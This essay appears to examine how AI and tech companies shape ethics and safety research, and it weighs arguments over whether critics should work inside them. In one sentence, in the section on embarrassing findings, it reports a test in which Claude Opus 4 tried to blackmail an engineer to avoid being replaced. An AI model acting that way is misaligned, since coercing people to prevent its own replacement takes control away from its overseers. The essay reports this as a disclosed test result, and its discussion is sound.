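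Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. This put the economists under the executive responsible for the company's political interests, though it does not prove that anyone altered a result. In October 2025 Chatterji also signed a note in a policy paper by OpenAI (2025). The paper went on to argue that access to AI, which OpenAI sells, "should be a right".

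OpenAI did later publish less favorable numbers in *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), which estimated that 18% of American jobs face a relatively high short-term risk of automation and that employment may fall in another 24%. Richmond stresses that these are not forecasts of job losses. The report is hard to reconcile with a ban on all bad news about jobs, but it came out four months after WIRED's story, so it cannot show what OpenAI would have released without the publicity.

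### Child safety research at Meta

Former Meta employees say the company's lawyers controlled what researchers could find out as well as what they could report. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 about Meta's virtual reality headsets. Four other current and former researchers supported their disclosure.

They date the change to late 2021, after the former product manager Frances Haugen leaked internal research on harm to teenagers. Sattizahn (2025) writes in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that from then on, researchers on sensitive subjects had to get a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports. Legal staff restricted topics, questions and methods, could halt a study under way, and softened or deleted findings afterwards. Savage (2025) recalls in *Statement of Cayce Savage* that the scrutiny kept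 tightening. She doubts that in 2023 she could have published her reports from the first half of 2022.

Sattizahn's survey found that 44% of headset users had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to racism and sexual advances. He says Meta then removed his questions about psychological harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also says that when his team learned that children in Germany had faced demands for sex acts and nude photographs, Meta told the team to erase the evidence.

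Savage proposed a study of how many users were underage. She confirmed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Hidden Harms* (2026), that Meta's chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million and that someone then cancelled it. Nobody told her why, but she believes that accurate ages would have forced Meta to close a great many accounts.

Internal documents support part of the testimony. In a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office (2025), senators cite a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on suicide, eating disorders and bullying. They also cite guidance against asking teenagers anything that might lead them to mention dieting or body image. *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (AFP, via SpaceDaily, 2025) reports that Meta advised researchers to avoid words such as "illegal".

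Meta called the claims "nonsense" built on selectively leaked documents. It told Roll Call (*Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms*, 2025) that it had never imposed a "blanket prohibition" on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies by its virtual reality division on issues including youth safety and well-being. Sattizahn answered at the hearing that the number "means nothing" because Meta was pruning the research.

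Meta's figure may well be correct without contradicting the testimony, since a company can approve 180 studies and still remove the most revealing question from each. Judging the dispute requires knowing how many proposals Meta refused or altered, and why, and the senators asked for those records. Sattizahn may bear a grudge, because Meta fired him in 2024, six months after he raised concerns about children's privacy law. But Savage describes the same controls, and some of the researchers who backed the two accounts still worked at Meta.

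If their account is right, Haugen's leak informed the public but also made later research harder. Managers told researchers that the restrictions would protect them from involvement in future leaks, and Savage feared that her own testimony would lead to more restrictions. Outside critics who depend on leaks risk making later research harder each time they use one.

### Counting ties to industry

Leaks cover only a few companies, so other researchers have looked for patterns in public records. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's. They counted sponsors and organisers at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, and FAccT, which specialises in fairness and accountability. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared what companies and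 universities publish about safety. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) concerns a neighbouring field, but it also examines the people who judge papers.

| Study | What it covers | What counts as a tie | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness, 2015 to 2019 | An organiser who works, or recently worked, for one of 14 large technology companies | All workshops but one |
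| Abdalla and Abdalla | FAccT's first three years | Sponsorship by one of those companies | Google every year; Microsoft and Facebook in two of the three |
| Strauss and colleagues | 1,178 safety and reliability papers, out of 9,439 on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | An author at one of five AI companies, compared with authors at six American universities | 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance and persuasion |
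| *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* | Prominent papers on social media | Any discernible tie of an author, then also of a reviewer or editor | Half had a tied author; only one in five was probably independent throughout |

Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the technology companies meant to influence anyone. The tobacco companies' motives became known only when lawsuits forced the release of their documents. But Google itself has made a similar argument about funding, when it questioned a campaign group's research because Google's competitor Oracle paid for it.

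Young, Katell and Krafft argued in a 2022 paper that the FAccT conference was open to corporate capture, drawing on medicine and public health, where company money has long raised such concerns. Some participants agreed. One, quoted in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), said that certain questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask" inside companies. Others wanted industry to find a way to contribute and pointed to its many good researchers. These are opinions, and nobody involved measured how corporate influence affected the conference's papers.

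Strauss and colleagues' results are less damning for companies than the 4% suggests. By their unadjusted totals, safety and reliability made up a larger share of companies' papers on generative AI than of universities'. The companies published mostly on aligning and testing models before release, and their attention to bias had faded. But the universities also wrote little about the risks of products in use, probably in part because companies hold the data. The count is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders lack access to data than that companies suppress research. The count also omits system cards, the reports developers publish alongside new models, in which many describe their models' faults.

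### What a count can miss

How a study defines a tie to industry can greatly change its results. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counts a paper on language technology as an industry paper if at least one author works in industry, whereas Strauss and colleagues would credit a company with half a paper if it employed two of a paper's four authors. Neither method detects a tie when a professor has a grant from Google. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) acknowledges this weakness in its own count and proposes that authors list every source of funding.

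Even a complete list would not show how the money affected the research. A grant may change a scientist's priorities, or a company may pick scientists who already share its own, and the study of social media research could not distinguish between the two. Disclosure may also do little to protect readers. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites experiments by Cain and colleagues in which people sometimes trusted an expert more after learning that the expert had a conflict of interest.

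Unpublished papers are even harder to count. Suppose a company runs 20 sound studies of a product, and half of them find a harm. Its reviewers release nine of the ten favourable studies and three of the ten unfavourable ones. Readers see 12 accurate papers and conclude that a quarter of the studies found harm, when half did. Medicine reduces this problem by having researchers register trials before starting them, so that outsiders can notice a missing result. AI companies have no equivalent register.

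### Findings that embarrassed the employer

Reviewers do approve some unfavorable findings, as Google's did with the paper on leaked personal data. Besides confirming the bias in its cropping tool, Twitter's researchers reported in 2021 that the company's timeline gave more reach to right-leaning politicians than to left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries they studied. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that in 84% of runs of a fictional test, its new model, Claude Opus 4, had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The same month, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) introduced a white paper on attacks against the company's own Gemini models.

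A finding is easier to publish if it also serves the company. DeepMind presented its white paper as an account of how it had built its "most secure model family to date", and Anthropic's blackmail result supported its long-standing warnings about AI. Twitter's timeline study is a stronger example of openness, because it concerned the company's main product and offered no fix.

Companies can also decide when, or whether, to report a fault. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust over its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks.

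## Arguments over whether to work inside the companies

Since companies began hiring ethics staff, critics have argued that people who worry about the harms of AI might do better to work elsewhere if a company can decide which of its researchers' findings the public sees. Safety researchers now have much the same dispute among themselves. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours takes a middle position in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024). It revised its guidance that May because the previous year's events had made it more concerned about such jobs, but it still thought some people should take them, depending on the role, the company and the person.

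### The case against joining

The critics argue that joining a company does more harm than good because the company decides which findings matter, ethics and safety staff lend it credibility, and their work makes its products easier to sell.

In *Technology Ethics in Action*, Bietti (2021) supports the first premise with examples of how little in-house ethicists control. Apple barred its philosopher in residence, Joshua Cohen, from making public appearances, and Microsoft's AI ethics board does not disclose the reasons for its decisions. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the death of George Floyd, not because of its own ethics process.

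Insiders can object that managers who have the last word may still take advice, as Google did when it sold face recognition only to vetted media customers. Bietti answers that in-house ethicists advise within the existing business model. They can ask for a better product, but they can hardly start a push for antitrust enforcement or for limits on AI in policing. The premise that managers have the last word is therefore much stronger against someone who hopes to change how a company makes money than against someone who hopes to fix a product.

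The second premise is the charge of ethics washing. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) describes ethics washing as a way for companies to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. On this view, companies benefit from treating ethics as a matter of individual engineers and technical problems such as biased algorithms, because this draws attention away from questions about power and profit. Bietti adds that people may accept a disputed product because ethicists were involved, which gives the company a "legitimacy buffer".

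Meredith Whittaker, who left Google after helping to organise the 2018 walkout, makes a similar charge about the outsiders whom companies support. In *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), she argues that modern AI depends on data and computing power that a few companies control, so academics who need them come to depend on the companies they study. She compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped what American academics worked on and punished dissenters. In a passage that Casilli, a professor at Telecom Paris, posted to a mailing list, she accuses companies of "funding and elevating their weakest critics". Safety researchers have their own version of the charge, which *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* calls "align-washing": companies use alignment work to look careful, avoid stricter rules and recruit talented idealists.

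An employee can try not to lend a company credibility. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained at length what his move did and did not endorse. He put the chance of AI destroying humanity's future in the double digits. He wrote that Anthropic had no adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that in a wiser world nobody would allow any company to try.

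Critics can reply that far more people will hear that Anthropic hired a philosopher than will read his essay, and Carlsmith admits that he may not be able to prevent some of this false reassurance. A better answer from employees is that they can also take credibility away from a company. Google's treatment of Gebru, for example, damaged its reputation because she had worked there. But employees can do this only if they are free to speak and willing to lose their jobs.

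The best example of the third premise is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and it made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Bietti's example is face recognition that makes more errors on Black people. A reviewer who corrects the errors but is not allowed to ask whether police should use the software at all mainly helps the company offer police a better product.

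One objection is that a product can be both safer and easier to sell, like a car with better brakes. Safety critics answer that AI companies spend their revenue on building more powerful models. If the danger grows with a model's power, a technique that makes today's model safer may bring a more dangerous one sooner. This reply applies less to ethics staff, since removing bias from a hiring tool does little to speed up AI research.

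Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion still depends on what would happen if the person stayed away. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, but argues that it is sometimes acceptable to work for organisations that are not. He accepts that a new employee will by default strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing, but thinks one person's work can push in the opposite direction by enough to outweigh that effect.

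Bietti's conclusion is more limited than that of many critics. She regards most corporate ethics as a façade but allows for exceptions, and she wants reform to start mainly outside the companies. She also objects to "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse the word. A critic who condemns a company's ethics board is already making a moral argument. People who dismiss ethics this way treat law as separate from morality, although legislators and judges regularly make moral choices. They also confuse ethics with corporate self-interest and set it against social justice, when any serious ethics must include justice.

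Harcourt (2026), in *Expert Comment*, warns critics that blaming AI can become a way to avoid our own responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems embody. That is a fair point about society as a whole, but the company has far more power than a single user over what it releases.

### The case for joining

Defenders of joining the companies argue that the important decisions happen inside, that safety work needs access to models and data, that somebody worse would otherwise take the job, and that insiders can warn the public.

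In support of working inside the companies, Carlsmith lists things that AI companies are unusually well placed to do, such as publishing evidence of alarming behaviour in their own models, setting standards for the industry and backing regulation. Opponents answer that a new employee has no say over the pace of development, which the most reckless competitor sets, and that many safety-minded people at OpenAI gave up and left. Defenders reply that what a company does depends partly on what its staff believe, and that raising the odds of a good outcome from 20% to 20.01% would be an extraordinary achievement for one person.

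A small improvement in the odds would be worth it, but small harms then matter just as much. A researcher who improves the odds by a hundredth of a percentage point may also speed the company up and leave everyone else less time to prepare. Nobody can measure either effect, so the argument mostly shows how much is at stake. Carlsmith himself is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

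The claim about access is the most convincing of the four, at least for technical work, because it is hard to study how a company trains a model without seeing the training. Whittaker's work suggests an objection, since she thinks companies influence research because researchers need what the companies own. But refusing access leaves that dependence in place and leaves the research to people with fewer doubts.

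The more access outside evaluators get, the less reason researchers have to join a company to get it, but so far evaluators usually see less than employees do. Some research needs no special access. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, found errors in face analysis by testing products that anyone could buy.

People who say that somebody worse would take the job assume that they would speed up dangerous work no more than the person hired in their place, that they would do noticeably more for safety, and that they could not do more good elsewhere. The first two assumptions can both be true, because someone can be an ordinary engineer with unusual concern about the risks. Opponents mostly dispute the third, arguing that policy work has too few technically skilled people and that anyone good enough for a leading AI company could do good research at a nonprofit.

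Carlsmith thinks his background suits the job at Anthropic unusually well, but says he is not sure he chose correctly. He also concedes that the company already employs too large a share of people working on AI safety, and that he is adding to the problem.

Companies use the same argument to justify building advanced AI, where it is more troubling because they all keep racing if each reasons that a worse developer would take its place. Carlsmith answers that some developers would race even if the others stopped. He admits that "other people will build it anyways" can be an excuse for someone who just wants to take part.

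Coxon's resignation is the best evidence that insiders can warn the public. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after his post, though chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to the surge. Unlike earlier warnings of this kind, his had the public support of colleagues who stayed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

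Opponents doubt that anyone should take a job at an AI company in order to warn the public later. Companies may reserve the most worrying information for senior people, an employee can usually blow the whistle only once, and there may never be a moment when the danger is obvious to outsiders. Coxon's case weakens some of these objections, because he was not especially senior and revealed no secret. But he had spent three years helping to build advanced AI before he gave his warning. Anyone considering such a plan should count the work they would do in the meantime against it.

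Employees who want to warn the public also need permission to speak, or must be willing to speak without it. Carlsmith negotiated his terms before he started at Anthropic. The company must approve what he writes about his own work there, but he may write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He says that if this arrangement does not work out, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. A junior engineer probably could not get the same terms.

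### A reviewer who saves a harmful product

The hardest case for insiders is one where they make a product safer but total harm rises because the product stays on sale longer. In a hypothetical example, a company releases a health chatbot that gives dangerous advice to 1,000 people a month, then withdraws it after two months when newspapers expose the problem. If an ethics reviewer had persuaded the team to add safeguards before the launch, the number would have fallen to 300 a month, but with no scandal the chatbot would have stayed on sale for a year. It would have given dangerous advice to 3,600 people instead of 2,000.

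| What happens | People harmed each month | Months on sale | Total harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer, and the scandal ends the product | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| No reviewer, and the product survives the scandal | 1,000 | 12 | 12,000 |
| The reviewer adds safeguards, and there is no scandal | 300 | 12 | 3,600 |

If the scandal was certain to end the product, the reviewer did harm, because 3,600 people suffered instead of 2,000. All three of the critics' premises hold here: the company chose to accept the safeguards but not to cancel the product, her review made the chatbot look respectable, and her work kept it on the market.

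Before the launch, however, nobody knows whether a scandal will end the product. If *p* is the probability that it will, the expected number of people harmed without the reviewer is 2,000*p* + 12,000(1 − *p*). This equals 3,600 when *p* is 0.84, so the reviewer does more harm than good only if the chance of cancellation is above 84%.

Companies are rarely that predictable. Amazon disputed the audit of its face analysis and suspended police use only well over a year later. But critics can add that a scandal may lead to a new law or discourage competitors from releasing something similar. If a cancellation also spared 4,000 people harm from other products, the reviewer would do net harm whenever the chance of cancellation was above 60%. The answer depends on how often scandals lead to lasting change, which neither side has measured.

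Counting the people harmed also leaves out a moral question. A reviewer who withholds a fix so that a scandal can happen is using the victims to make a point, and many people would consider that wrong regardless of how many people are harmed overall. Critics can respond that she should never have taken such a job. Once she has it, she can at least advise against the launch in writing, offer the safeguards only as a second-best option, and ask the company not to present her review as approval. This would keep most of the benefit and lend the company less credibility, though managers might not consult her again.

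### Refused money and protests at the office

Some critics have turned down company money in protest. After Google parted with Gebru and Mitchell, Luke Stark, who studies AI ethics at Western University in Canada, declined a $60,000 award from the company in March 2021. The FAccT conference suspended Google's sponsorship the same month. In May, three groups that support under-represented researchers, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, said they would no longer take Google's money.

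These sums were trivial to Google, but the refusals denied it the good reputation that critics accuse it of buying. Refusing was harder on the people who did it. In a blog post that month, Balkan (2021) wanted others to celebrate and support researchers who make such sacrifices. He rejected the defence that good people work at large technology companies, but he put much of the blame on a system in which academics may have no other way to advance.

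Critics who take no money from a company they oppose can still end up helping it. Someone who attacks a social network on that network gives people another reason to visit it, but someone who leaves may lose the audience. *To Post or Not to Post* (Sætra, 2025) examines this problem using X as its example, and distinguishes between ethicists who describe, those who judge and those who try to bring about change. An ethicist who only describes X can reasonably stay there to observe it. One who urges everybody else to leave while staying will look like a hypocrite, and has more reason to work through legislators and courts, which are independent of the company.

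Safety critics have protested outside AI companies' offices. In July 2026 hundreds of people met outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, AI researchers and local residents protested at its headquarters, according to Katsuyama's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (2026).

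A few days later, a protester who goes by the name Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same company. Callender wanted Anthropic to stop developing AI, especially through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, and to spend at least 80% of its "cash and revenue" on lobbying for a treaty, according to Davis (2026) in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that Callender set eight conditions in all and would end the strike if any one was met. Callender expected a strike of 40 days or more to be "bad press" for Anthropic and planned to target OpenAI next, according to Ferreira (2026) in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

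Such protests are still unusual. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between how urgent safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. Someone who expects a catastrophe can still reject a tactic because it seems likely to fail or to put the public off, so the gap need not mean, as a sceptic might conclude, that advocates do not believe their own warnings.

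### How staff answer the criticism

Much of the criticism that reaches staff is about their motives. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one reader asked why he was comfortable taking Anthropic shares when his work might one day convince him that the company should stop training or releasing a model. An Anthropic employee replied that they had never noticed thinking about their own shares when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. Another reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them.

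The employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably suspect this, and wrote, "You're well within your rights to not believe me". The employee was more worried about other sources of bias, including friends at work, a secure high-status job, the pleasure of having inside information and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings. Giving up shares would not remove any of these biases. Rakova and colleagues had noticed similar unease between company staff and academics at conferences.

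Carlsmith said the reader's question had made him think harder. He decided to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own freedom and his family, and to reconsider once he knew the job better. Critics cannot observe whether money sways him, but they could see him give up the shares, which is why some readers wanted him in particular to do so. Others thought a warning might persuade colleagues more if it came from someone who stood to lose as much as they did.

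### Why ethics critics and safety critics distrust each other

Critics who worry about bias or surveillance and critics who worry about losing control of AI often suspect each other of helping the companies. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, calls research on giving AI the right values a form of ethics washing. In her view, it replaces public problems of injustice, which would be expensive for technology companies to solve, with "science fiction". Whittaker made a related complaint in an interview with Slate. As Belshaw describes it in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she contrasts the harm marginalised people suffer now with the harm very powerful people might suffer later.

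Some safety critics think that making a chatbot less racist does little to stop a much more capable system from escaping human control. They worry that a company can do the easier work, call it safety, and keep building more capable systems.

Safety critics and ethics critics have real reasons to compete over laws and budgets. California's SB 53, for example, focuses on single catastrophes, which suits safety critics much better than ethics critics, who mostly worry about harms that reach people one at a time. Yet both groups accuse companies of using well-meaning staff for show, and both would gain from stronger whistleblower protection and better access for outsiders.

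### Which premises evidence could test

Most of the premises are claims of fact, though often the companies hold the records that would test them.

| Premise | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| The company decides which findings matter | How many staff recommendations managers accept, sorted by what each would cost the company |
| Staff lend it credibility | Experiments in which customers, investors or legislators judge a company with and without knowing about its ethics or safety staff |
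| Their work makes products easier to sell | Whether sales rise or releases come sooner after a company adopts a safety technique |
| Decisions are made inside | How many launches changed because of staff, and how many because of the press, the courts or regulators |
| Safety work needs inside access | Which faults employees, outside evaluators and ordinary users each find in the same model |
| Someone worse would take the job | The views and later work of the people who came second for safety jobs |
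| Insiders can warn the public | Whether the same warning changes more minds when it comes from an employee |

The conclusions also depend on values. Suppose the records showed that a typical safety researcher slightly reduces the danger from a company that is dangerous overall. Some people would see that as a good reason to apply, while others would still think it wrong to help build something that could kill everyone, even in a job that slightly lowers that risk.
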